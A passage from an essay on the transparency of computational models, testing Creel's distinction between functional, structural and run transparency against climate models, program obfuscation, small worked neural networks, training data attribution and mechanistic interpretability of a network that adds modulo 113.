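The bank could use the same approach to find out whether the applicant's postcode affected the advice. It could run the model 100 times on her application unchanged and 100 times with a different postcode. If the model advised against the loan 90 times with her own postcode and 20 times with the other, the bank and the applicant could tell that the postcode made a difference without understanding the numbers in the trace.

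The log is still useful because it lets the bank keep everything else the same. Otherwise a difference might come from a software update rather than the postcode.

A test is harder to interpret when the output doesn't change. The model might have got the same information about her neighbourhood from the name of her school. The perceptrons that compute AND and OR both return 1 when both inputs are 1. Switching off either input makes the AND perceptron return 0, which shows that the input mattered, but the OR perceptron still returns 1. Someone who tested the OR perceptron's inputs one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, when in fact it needs at least one of them.

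Switching off both features solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 1,000 features are active on a prompt, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The problem also arises in practice, since Claude had both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Changes inside the network carry a different risk, because they may put it into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. To make Claude give a synonym for "small" instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues set the "synonym" features to six times their activity in an ordinary prompt, though the intervention began to work at about four times. This shows that the features can control the answer when amplified that much, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal strength.

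Changing the postcode avoids this problem, because many real applicants have the other postcode. But if the advice changed, the bank would know only that the postcode mattered, not whether the model had used it to estimate the value of her house or to guess her race.

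## Whether one kind of transparency can be had without the others

The bank had a complete log of its model's run and could repeat the run with a different postcode, but it still didn't know how the model used the postcode. It had run transparency without the other two kinds. Creel claims that the three kinds are "dissociable", meaning that a person can have any one without either of the others, though work on one will sometimes improve another.

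### Does taking a program apart reveal its algorithm?

Creel presents her claim as a correction to earlier philosophers such as Humphreys, who proposed breaking a process down into acceptable steps and thought this would also provide an "explicit algorithm". She replies that knowing the steps does not guarantee knowing the algorithm. For example, a newcomer who can list a climate model's blocks may not see what procedure they carry out together.

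This is a good argument against Humphreys, but it does not show that functional and structural transparency are independent. Creel describes Humphreys's decomposition as only a partial form of structural transparency. Knowing the parts superficially might not reveal the algorithm, even if fully understanding the code always would.

### Locating the sub-model at fault

Creel also criticizes Lenhard and Winsberg's account of climate models, which consist of many sub-models patched together with kludges. By their criterion, scientists understand a model when they can identify "the extent to which each of the sub-models" contributes to its successes and failures. Creel treats this as a less demanding version of structural transparency than Humphreys's, because it does not require knowing how the sub-models are related.

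Lenhard and Winsberg doubt that anyone can meet the criterion, partly because of what they call *fuzzy modularity*. O'Loughlin explains that the sub-models affect one another throughout a run, so the output is not the sum of their separate results. If a model is 2 °C too warm only when it contains both a new cloud sub-model and a new chemistry sub-model, restoring the old version of either one removes the whole error. By that test each is responsible for 2 °C, which makes 4 °C in total, so it is not obvious how much of the error is due to the cloud sub-model. Someone who knew exactly how the two sub-models interacted would understand the error but still be unable to divide it between them.

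O'Loughlin similarly complains that the words "the extent to which" are obscure. When scientists trace a model's error to its clouds, a sceptic can always ask whether the clouds caused 100% or 50% of it. He also questions Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence, which comes from projects that compare many climate models. Scientists in these projects had hoped to attribute errors to particular sub-models but largely postponed the attempt. O'Loughlin thinks the number of models, and how little scientists may know about each, explain this better than the complexity of any single model.

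Creel herself objects that locating a success or failure need not reveal the algorithm. Her example is the economist Ray Fair's 1978 model of American presidential elections. As she describes it, the model implies that the party in power will win if the economy is doing well, whatever else happens. The correlation is fairly robust, and the model's success can be located in that one component. But later writers complained that it was not a satisfying theory without an explanation of the processes behind it.

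Fair's model is a poor example because it leaves the behaviour of voters obscure, rather than the workings of a program. A made-up formula of the same kind might predict that the governing party's share of the vote will be 48% plus the growth rate, or 51% when growth is 3%. A program could calculate this in one line, and anyone could know its algorithm, its code and every detail of its run without knowing why voters reward growth.

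A better example is an accountant whose payroll program has started to underpay people. She restores last year's version of the tax module and the error disappears. She has located the failure, but she has not read either version and does not know how the program calculates anyone's pay. This supports Creel's conclusion, though in the passages Creel quotes, Lenhard and Winsberg do not claim that locating failures would reveal the algorithm.

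### Three test cases

To establish full independence, Creel needs a case of each kind of transparency without the other two.

Functional transparency is easy to find without the other two kinds. A programmer who needs to look up names in a sorted list can call a library's *binary search*, which checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeats. A list of a million names takes at most 20 checks. She knows the algorithm from a textbook, and she knows from the documentation that the library uses it. She has never read the library's code and keeps no logs, so she lacks structural and run transparency.

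Someone who knows that a program looks up names by binary search can't tell from that whether its code has faults. The code might find the middle position by adding the lowest and highest remaining positions and halving the sum. If those positions are 1,200,000,000 and 1,600,000,000, the sum is too big for a signed 32-bit number and wraps round to a negative one. Halving it gives −747,483,648, and the program crashes when it looks for a name at that position. Java's standard library contained this fault for about nine years, during which its documentation described the algorithm correctly.

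Run transparency is also possible on its own, at least if it only requires an accurate record of the run. Climate models have more than a million lines of code, and according to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), no individual scientist fully understands one. A technician who understands none of the code can still log a run and replay it exactly. If the replay gives a different temperature for Madrid, she can infer that the hardware failed in one of the two runs. A team of scientists might jointly understand the climate model, but the technician could also log and replay an evolved program that nobody understands.

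However, she could not always explain the wrong temperature. When the flipped bit turned 5,050 into 954, explaining the result required knowing that the bit belonged to the running total. Run transparency can provide a record of what happened without the other kinds, but explaining why the run came out as it did usually requires some knowledge of the code.

The hardest case to find is structural transparency without functional transparency. Suppose a new employee comes across this function in an old program, with no comments and no documentation:

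```c
uint32_t f(uint32_t a, uint32_t b) {
    uint32_t r = 0;
    while (a > 0) {
        if (a % 2 == 1) r = r + b;
        a = a / 2;
        b = b * 2;
    }
    return r;
}
```

The code repeatedly halves `a`, dropping any remainder, and doubles `b`. Whenever `a` is odd, it adds the current `b` to `r`. If `a` starts at 13 and `b` at 11, then `a` goes through 13, 6, 3 and 1 while `b` goes through 11, 22, 44 and 88. The code skips 22, because 6 is even, and returns 11 + 44 + 88 = 143.

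The employee can work all this out, and she can also see that the loop ends after at most 32 passes, that it would run forever if someone deleted the halving line, and that swapping the last two lines of the loop would make no difference. But she may not notice that 143 is 13 times 11. The function multiplies by splitting `a` into powers of two. Since 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, it adds 88, 44 and 11 to get 143. If nobody at the company recognises this, the procedure remains unidentified even though the code is readable.

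### Two readings of structural transparency

Whether the employee has structural transparency depends on which of Creel's descriptions we use. She usually describes it as knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. But she also describes it, without mentioning an algorithm, as understanding "how the code as written brings about the result of the program".

If structural transparency is knowing how the code realises the *algorithm*, the employee doesn't have it. She doesn't know that the code multiplies by powers of two, and nobody can know how a program realises an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it realises. On this definition, structural transparency requires functional transparency, so Creel's independence claim is false. Functional transparency is still possible without structural transparency, since the programmer with the library knows the algorithm but not how the code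 realises it.

Creel could reply that the employee does know how the code realises the algorithm and only fails to recognise which algorithm it is. But she lacks more than the algorithm's name, because if she were shown another program that splits 13 into 8, 4 and 1, starting with the largest part, she would have no reason to think that the two programs work on the same principle.

If structural transparency is knowing how the code produces its *result*, the employee has it. She can explain where the 143 came from and predict what the function will do with other inputs or after a change to a line. She lacks functional transparency, so under this definition someone can have structural transparency without it.

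The employee knows every exact step, so she does know the algorithm if it is described in enough detail. But Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of the high-level rules that the program follows as a whole, and the employee has not found those. Structural and functional transparency are therefore independent only if structural transparency is understood in terms of the result and functional transparency is kept at this higher level.

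In long programs the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate. Nobody can keep track of a million lines individually, so anyone who understood how they jointly produced a result would almost certainly have grouped them into larger operations, and a description of those operations starts to look like an algorithm. The two also come close in *Transparency as Answerability*, where Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) analyse decision processes, including a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, by mapping what information exists and how it flows. They call a question "structural" if it can be answered from such a map, without details of the implementation or of a particular run. They note that for software, what they call structural is often closer to Creel's functional transparency than to her structural kind.

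### Having the code without understanding it

Knowing how code produces its result requires much more than having the code. Canetti's lecture slides *Program Obfuscation* show two short C programs that print the prime numbers below 100. One is easy to read and checks whether each number is divisible by any smaller number up to its square root. The other has variables with names such as `__`, `___` and `____`, and no visible loop.

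A reader can decode the second program with patience. Its single counter goes up by one each time, and the program treats it as two numbers side by side. When the counter reaches 1,507, the program checks whether 7 divides 15. It also tries every smaller number from 2 upwards as a divisor instead of stopping at the square root, so the two programs differ in procedure as well as appearance. Before decoding the program, the reader can see all the code, run it and log every step, but has neither functional nor structural transparency.

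*Obfuscation* means making a program hard to understand without changing what it returns. It often happens by accident. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) joke in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and Barak (2016) remarks in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* that even ten lines of code can be extremely difficult to understand. Companies also obfuscate their software deliberately to stop customers from copying or modifying it, but determined readers regularly undo the obfuscation.

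Cryptographers want to hide a program's method with a guarantee that no reader could recover it. Suppose Alice discovers a fast way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses her method to break a certain code, but she doesn't want him to be able to extract the method and factor numbers himself.

The strongest guarantee is that the obfuscated program should be a *virtual black box*. Whatever Bob can efficiently work out from the code, he could also have worked out by submitting inputs to the program and looking at the outputs. In symbols, for every efficient procedure A that examines the obfuscated program O(P) and answers 0 or 1, there must be an efficient procedure S such that

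```
| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1] | ≤ α(|P|)
```

The notation S^P means that S can query P but cannot see its code, and the input 1^|P| gives S only the program's length. The function α must be *negligible*, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as programs get longer. If a program met this condition, having its code would be no more informative than querying it.

### The 2001 impossibility result

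Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof starts with two programs, C and D, which share two secret strings of, say, 128 random bits each:

- C returns the second secret if its input is the first secret. For any other input it returns zeros.
- D takes *another program* as its input. It runs that program on the first secret and returns 1 if the result is the second secret, and 0 otherwise.

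Someone who has obfuscated versions of C and D can give C's code to D as input. However scrambled the code is, C still returns the right string, so D returns 1. If C were replaced with a program that always returns zeros, D would return 0. Someone who could only query the two programs would have no code to give D. To tell C from the replacement, they would have to guess a 128-bit secret, and trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

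The code therefore reveals something that queries do not. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into one program, with an extra input that selects between them. They also constructed programs whose original source code a reader can reconstruct from any equivalent code, however scrambled.

The theorem does not imply that anyone with a program's code can understand it. The person who feeds C to D learns a fact about C mechanically, without understanding how either program works. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. The result leaves open whether obfuscation can hide how many useful programs work, and cryptographers have achieved forms of it for very simple ones, such as a program that accepts a single password.

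### What weaker obfuscation can hide

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same length and the same input-output function, no one should be able to efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n meet these conditions if both accept only inputs up to 65,535, where they always agree, and the shorter one is padded to the same length with instructions that do nothing. Someone given the obfuscated version of one of them then cannot efficiently work out which it was.

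Indistinguishability obfuscation offers no guarantee for programs that return different results, and it does not ensure that any particular secret stays hidden. But in one sense no obfuscator could do better. If it were applied to the output of any other obfuscator, the result would hide at least as much as that output did. The output computes the same function as the original program, so if the original were padded to the same length, nobody could tell the obfuscated versions of the two apart. Obfuscating the padded original therefore hides just as much.

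For years nobody knew whether an efficient method of indistinguishability obfuscation existed. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed one whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible. It is efficient in theory because its running time grows as a polynomial, but *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) estimates that methods of this type would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, estimate that their design speeds up one stage by a factor of at least 2^118, but another stage remains very slow and the design relies on less tested assumptions. They say that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical".

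Obfuscation is impractical, but it can still show what is possible in principle. Suppose a seller obfuscates the formula program and truthfully tells a buyer which algorithm she started with. If the buyer has good reason to trust her, he knows the algorithm. He also has all the code and can log every step of every run. But he cannot find the formula in the code or confirm what the seller told him, because an obfuscated version of the loop program would pass any efficient test equally well.

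## Which kinds trained neural networks lack

The seller of an obfuscated program could tell a buyer which algorithm she started with. Nobody can do the same for a trained neural network, because its engineers never had an algorithm for the task. They started with random weights and a learning algorithm for adjusting them. One program trains the network and another runs it on new inputs, and a person may understand one of these programs much better than the other.

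### The program that does the training

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. Its only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The learning program measures the error as (6 − 2w)² and repeatedly applies this rule:

```
new w = old w − ε × slope of the error
```

The slope here is −4(6 − 2w). The *learning rate*, ε, controls the size of the steps. If w starts at 1 and ε is 0.1, the slope is −16 and w rises to 2.6. The next steps take it to 2.92 and 2.984, approaching 3. Engineers use versions of this method, called *gradient descent*, to train networks with billions of weights, where the error has a separate slope for each weight.

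Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, conclude that training is functionally and structurally transparent. Students often write training programs in their first machine learning course, and anyone can read the standard versions in public code libraries. Duede and Davey argue that the same is not true of the trained network.

### A network small enough to read

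Some networks are simple enough to understand completely. Take the logical operation *exclusive-or*, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single perceptron cannot compute it. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold while their sum did not, which is possible only if the threshold is negative, and then the perceptron would also return 1 for two zeros. But a network with two hidden units, h1 and h2, can do it:

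```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

ReLU is a common rule that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts the 1s. If there are two, h2 becomes 1, and subtracting it twice brings the total back to 0.

The following network looks quite different:

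```
h1 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5)
h2 = ReLU(3·x1 + 3·x2)
y  = −4·h1 + h2/3
```

The second network is the first with its units in reverse order and on different scales. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing the outgoing weight by that number cancels the change. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, including fractions. Each unit can be rescaled in infinitely many ways, and ten units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

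Separately trained networks may also differ in this way, and *WeightCode* (2026) notes that a numerical edit worked out for one may therefore not suit another. In the original exclusive-or network, adding 1 to the outgoing weight of h2 makes it compute OR. The same edit makes the rearranged network return 4 when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

Other changes to the weights replace the method itself:

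```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

This network also computes exclusive-or, but it measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting the 1s. The two methods can give different outputs for fractions, such as when both inputs are 0.5 and the counting network returns 1 but the difference network returns 0. So a new set of weights may or may not implement a new algorithm, and a person has to understand the weights to find out.

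### Are the weights data or code?

The same short program can run all three networks. In Python it could look like this:

```python
def run(layers, x):
    for W, b in layers[:-1]:
        x = relu(W @ x + b)
    W, b = layers[-1]
    return W @ x + b
```

Here `W` is a layer's table of weights, and `@` multiplies that table by the inputs. `b` holds constants such as the −1 above, which training also sets. With larger tables, the same lines could run an image classifier.

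If we count the weights as data that this program reads, the trained network is transparent in all three ways. The algorithm is to multiply, add and apply ReLU, layer by layer. The code is easy to follow, and the engineers can log each run, including the weights. But understanding the short program in these ways does not explain how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

If we count the weights as code, the short program is more like the software that runs Python scripts. That software treats every script as input data, but someone could understand it perfectly without understanding a particular script. Whether something is data or code depends on which program we are asking about. The counting network and the difference network follow different procedures only because their weights differ, so to explain either procedure we have to treat the weights as part of the program.

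In November 2026 researchers showed that weights can literally hold a program. A group at MIT had reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could write a network's weights directly, without training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had the model write a network that plays Breakout, a computer game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. They then asked two models to translate the weights back into Python without running the network. Both translations gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

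Astra had made only 4% of that network's weights nonzero, whereas training makes nearly all of them nonzero. Astra did much worse at writing networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short list of rules. Those networks got about 50% of the digits right, while a trained network of the same shape got 97%. A far simpler method, which compares each picture with the average picture of each digit, got 82%.

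The averaging method makes the distinction between data and code less clear. A one-layer network can carry out the method using the ten average pictures as its weights, and most people would call those pictures data. In a large network, some weights may similarly store facts and others may work more like instructions, but the file doesn't label which are which.

### Functional or structural opacity?

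Creel notes that a person with the weights and an input picture could trace every neuron's response, at least in a smaller network, and predict the result. She says it is possible, in that sense, to know how the code realises the algorithm. But the person would not know why the network succeeded, or how much each neuron contributed. She concludes that "we lack functional transparency".

Her reason is that nobody knows how the learned algorithm "brings about the classification result". This is almost exactly how she describes structural transparency elsewhere. She also concedes too much about small networks by her own standards, since she objected to Lipton that tracing one path through a program does not make the whole program transparent. Tracing a network's response to one picture gives run transparency about that run. Her conclusion about functional transparency is still right for most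 trained networks, because nobody can state the rules they follow.

Duede and Davey go further and say that trained networks are opaque at the algorithmic level "and, thus, at the structural level, as well". They imagine a network that mathematicians have trained to decide whether four colours suffice for a map. The mathematicians might know which map the network was processing at any moment, but not how it was evaluating the map. By contrast, Appel and Haken knew exactly how their program for the four-colour theorem checked each case.

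The word "thus" is justified only if structural transparency means knowing how the code realises the algorithm. The employee with the undocumented multiplication function understood how the code produced its result without recognising the algorithm. Nobody has even that understanding of a network with billions of weights, so such a network lacks structural transparency under either definition.

| Kind | Learning program | Trained network, weights as data | Trained network, weights as code |
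|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | yes: gradient descent | yes: multiply, add, apply ReLU | usually no |
| Structural | in part: the code is clear, but its results are hard to predict | yes | usually no, except in very small networks |
| Run | yes, if engineers log the data, their order, the seed and the hardware | yes, if they log the input, weights and hardware | yes, from the same log, but the numbers have no labels |

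### Søgaard's test of five properties

In 2023 Anders Søgaard, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked which properties of neural networks make them opaque. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why it generally returns the outputs it does. He calls it *training-opaque* if they cannot tell how the training data led to its weights. In his view, both are kinds of functional opacity.

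In his test, he takes a type of model that people find easy to understand, adds one property, and checks whether the model has become opaque. He begins with small decision trees and with *Naive Bayes* classifiers, which estimate how strongly each feature, such as a sneeze, indicates each answer, treating each feature separately.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
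|---|---|---|---|
| Size | a great many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | values on a continuous scale | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs that don't simply add up or scale with the inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | internal quantities with no assigned meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | training on small batches, one after another | no | yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

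Decision trees, for example, are nonlinear, and people easily understand small ones. The counting network also supports Søgaard on this point. It is nonlinear, accepts continuous values and has unlabeled hidden units, but it is easy to understand because it is small.

Size is not quite enough for inference-opacity, though. The counting network has a larger relative that takes 1,000 inputs and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If s is the sum of the inputs, it computes

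```
y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) + …
```

up to ReLU(s − 999). The output rises to 1 when s is 1, falls to 0 when s is 2, and continues in a zigzag. The network has a million weights between its inputs and its hidden units, all equal to 1, and one line describes it completely. A network becomes inference-opaque when it is large and nobody has a short description of what its weights do. Søgaard's own argument relies on something similar, since he stresses that many problems have no solution that uses only a few variables.

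A Naive Bayes classifier may have a million parameters, but anyone can check one of them by counting, for example, how many flu patients in the data had a sneeze. Neural network weights can't be checked this way because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous steps. Suppose a network's output is just its weight w, which starts at 0, and each training example moves w halfway to a target. The final weight then depends on the order of the examples. If the targets are 1 and then 3, w goes to 0.5 and then 1.75. If they come in the opposite order, w goes to 1.5 and then 1.25.

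Søgaard classifies training-opacity as mainly functional, but he also points out that engineers usually do not keep a record of the order. The engineers know the learning algorithm but lack a record of one execution of it, which they could have kept. Training-opacity is therefore mainly a lack of run transparency about the learning program.

### How a network learns and what it learns

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction between opacity about how a network changes in response to data and opacity about what it has learned, meaning which patterns in the data its success depends on. He argues that researchers can investigate each without the other.

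In one of his examples, from particle physics, physicists trained networks to distinguish simulated signs of a hypothetical particle from ordinary background events. To find out what the networks relied on, they removed all information about the particle's mass from the data. The networks could then no longer tell signal from background for one version of the particle. For another version, they still could to some extent, until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which the particle's products fly apart. The physicists learned what information the networks relied on without studying how training had changed the weights.

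Such an experiment provides only coarse functional transparency. The physicists could say that the networks used the mass, but not how they calculated it. Similarly, the bank could discover that a postcode affected its model's advice without finding out how.

What a network has learned also depends partly on the world, so someone could know every weight and still not know what the network has learned. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested Astra on building, repairing and analysing small networks. Astra passed all 448 tests whose answers followed from the weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 228 came in tests on trained networks where the right answer also depended on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs of pets. For example, a network may respond strongly to a certain patch of brown, but its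 weights do not record how many breeds of dog have such a patch.

### Is some opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that keeping a record of training would not be enough to make it transparent. They grant that researchers can have the learning algorithm, settings, data and source code, and so a complete description of how the weights change. But researchers still do not understand much of what happens. They have struggled, for example, to explain why some networks perform well on new data even after they have fitted errors in their training data.

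Stein and Raidl trace this opacity to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and dependence on outside conditions.

A network with two weights can illustrate the first two. Suppose it multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and has to learn to return 1 for the input 1. The slope of the squared error for w1 is −2(1 − w1·w2)·w2, which contains w2, and the slope for w2 likewise contains w1. This creates feedback, because each change to one weight alters the next change to the other. If the steps are small, both weights rise towards 1 when they start at 0.1 and fall towards −1 when they start at −0.1, which gives the same function. If both start at 0, both slopes are 0 and the weights never change.

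According to Stein and Raidl, the exact starting weights in real networks matter less than how they are chosen. Engineers draw them at random from some range, and a modest change to the range can decide whether training succeeds. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues in which a network learned its task with one range and failed with another.

The outside conditions are the training data. In an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, changing a single training picture reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. The change was too small for a person to see, so nobody could have anticipated its effect by looking at the picture.

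Because of the feedback, researchers usually cannot derive a formula for how a realistic network's weights will develop, so they have to run experiments and generalise from the results. They also lack what Stein and Raidl call *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to foresee the broad effects of a choice without calculating them exactly. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because removing the three features would fundamentally change how networks learn.

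This argument shows that the three features will persist, but not that the opacity will. The network with two weights has feedback and is sensitive to its starting point, yet a few lines of algebra explain everything it does. He's team could also explain its result. ReLU turns about half of a layer's signals into 0, so unless the starting weights are large enough to compensate, the typical signal shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each layer. After 30 layers it is about 33,000 times smaller, and the network hardly learns. Engineers who know this can choose starting weights that prevent the shrinkage.

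Sensitivity also doesn't rule out understanding. Stein and Raidl themselves discuss a rule from population biology that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step. After ten steps, x is about 0.530 if it started at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it started at 0.52. Mathematicians know exactly why. If we write x as sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so a small difference in θ grows 1,024-fold in ten steps.

Stein and Raidl also say that the opacity does not come from cognitive limitation. This is hard to reconcile with their account of pragmatic understanding, which depends on what a scientist can foresee without exact calculation, since a being that could do gradient descent in its head might foresee much more.

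Training seems "irreducible" in the narrower sense that there is probably no general way to find the exact weights it will produce without doing about as much work as training itself. But a researcher may still be able to explain a result that they could not predict, and may understand broader features, such as how fast the error falls, without being able to follow individual weights. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that coarser descriptions are a promising route.

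Their examples count against the view that training is already structurally transparent. The engineer who wrote the gradient descent code understands each line of it, but often cannot say what it will do with a new data set or a different range of starting weights. If structural transparency means understanding how the code produces its result, she has only part of that understanding.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

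Someone might want to know only which training examples led to a particular answer. The most direct way to find out is to leave out an example, train again and compare the answers, but even this result may hold for only one training run. In the network with the targets 1 and 3, leaving out the target 1 gives a final weight of 1.5. Including it raises the final weight to 1.75 if it comes first and lowers it to 1.25 if it comes last.

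Nobody can retrain a large language model for each of its billions of examples. *Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang introduced to neural networks, estimate the effect instead:

```
influence of z on t ≈ −∇L(t) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
```

Here z is the training example, t is the answer in question, and ∇L is the list of slopes of the error, one for each weight. A negative result means that counting z more heavily in training would have reduced the error on t. H is a table of how each slope changes with every weight. For a model with a billion weights, the table would have 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

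Some developers look for training text that resembles the answer instead of estimating the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages most similar in meaning to the answer, because the calculation with H is not feasible at the system's scale. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool, looks for training text that shares wording with the answer. Such tools can find a likely source quickly. But if thousands of web pages say that Austin is the capital of Texas, the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without the page that the tool displays.

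Training data attribution methods often disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven language models. Some methods used gradients of the model's error, some used the model's internal values, and others compared texts by meaning or by shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples, but agreement between kinds was low and depended on the task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods measure different things that are all called influence. If so, the question "Which examples led to this answer?" has no single correct answer until someone specifies what "led to" means.

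One way to check a data attribution method is to compare its estimates with the results of retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) does this. Its method makes two versions of a model, one with the weights nudged towards a given answer and one with them nudged away from it, and finds the training examples whose error differs most between the two. The estimates agreed strongly with the results of training models again from scratch.

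Other researchers want to record the sources during training. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that tracing afterwards is only approximate, and becomes unstable when developers train a model in several stages on different data. It proposes teaching the model to report which data its answers came from. Unlike a log, these reports are themselves outputs of the network. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model that makes its predictions partly through "prototypes", so a user can see how much each one raised or lowered the probability of a word. It does not yet connect these predictions to the documents behind them.

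When tracing works, it provides some run transparency about the learning program but reveals little about the trained network's algorithm. An engineer might discover that one arithmetic textbook strongly influenced the answer "95" without learning whether the network carries digits or combines a rough estimate with a last digit.

### Dumbbells with arms

The distinction between the two programs also helps make sense of a puzzling claim by Creel. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka 2015) described a method, later known as DeepDream, for finding out what an image classifier responds to. The method starts with random noise and gradually alters it to raise the network's score for, say, a banana. It also requires neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in natural pictures, because it does not work well otherwise. The pictures it produced for dumbbells showed them with muscular arms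 attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

Creel says that these pictures increased run transparency because they revealed features of the training data that would otherwise have been hard to discover. But the pictures show what generally raises the trained network's score for dumbbells, not how it classified any particular photograph. Creel also says that they support a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses, which sounds like functional transparency.

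Even that may be too strong, because the method finds inputs that receive a high score but does not show how the network calculates the score. If the method were applied to the counting network, starting at (0.4, 0.4), it would raise both inputs equally and stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. Someone who saw only this result could easily conclude that the network detects two medium-sized inputs, when it is meant to detect a single 1.

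Creel's claim makes more sense if she means the training run. The training photographs were the input to that run, so knowing that most of the dumbbells in them appeared with arms would be run transparency about the learning program. But the generated pictures are only indirect evidence of this. Arms could raise the score even if a tenth of the training photographs showed dumbbells lying on the floor. The engineers would have had to look through the photographs to find out whether any showed a dumbbell without an arm.

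## Whether a trained network's algorithm can be recovered in principle

Nobody can state the rules that most trained networks follow, but this might only mean that nobody has found them yet. An algorithm can be recovered in principle only if it exists, a search for it is feasible, and a person can understand the result. The standard test case is a network that does a simple kind of arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

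Addition *modulo 113* is ordinary addition, except that the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The 113 numbers from 0 to 112 make 12,769 pairs to add. Someone could list the right answer for every pair, and have all the code, weights and logs of a network that has learned this task, without knowing how the network adds.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm of one such network. It is a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, with roughly 227,000 weights and a layer of 512 neurons. It takes two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score.

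The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. The angles add up to 477.9°, or a full turn plus 117.9°, which is the position of 37.

The network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, rather than as an angle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two identities that students learn in trigonometry, and then uses a third to compare the sum with each candidate answer c:

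```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

The last quantity is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. On a single circle, the numbers next to the right answer score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. On circle k, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, each step of 1 moves the position k/113 of the way round, so w is 2πk/113. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer more than 2.6.

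Nanda and colleagues first suspected an algorithm like this when they saw that the network's weights and activity rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They then tested whether their formula could predict the network's scores. It explained 95% of the variation across about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer.

They also intervened in the network. Removing any one of the five circles from its scores made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single circle, did not change the network's accuracy.

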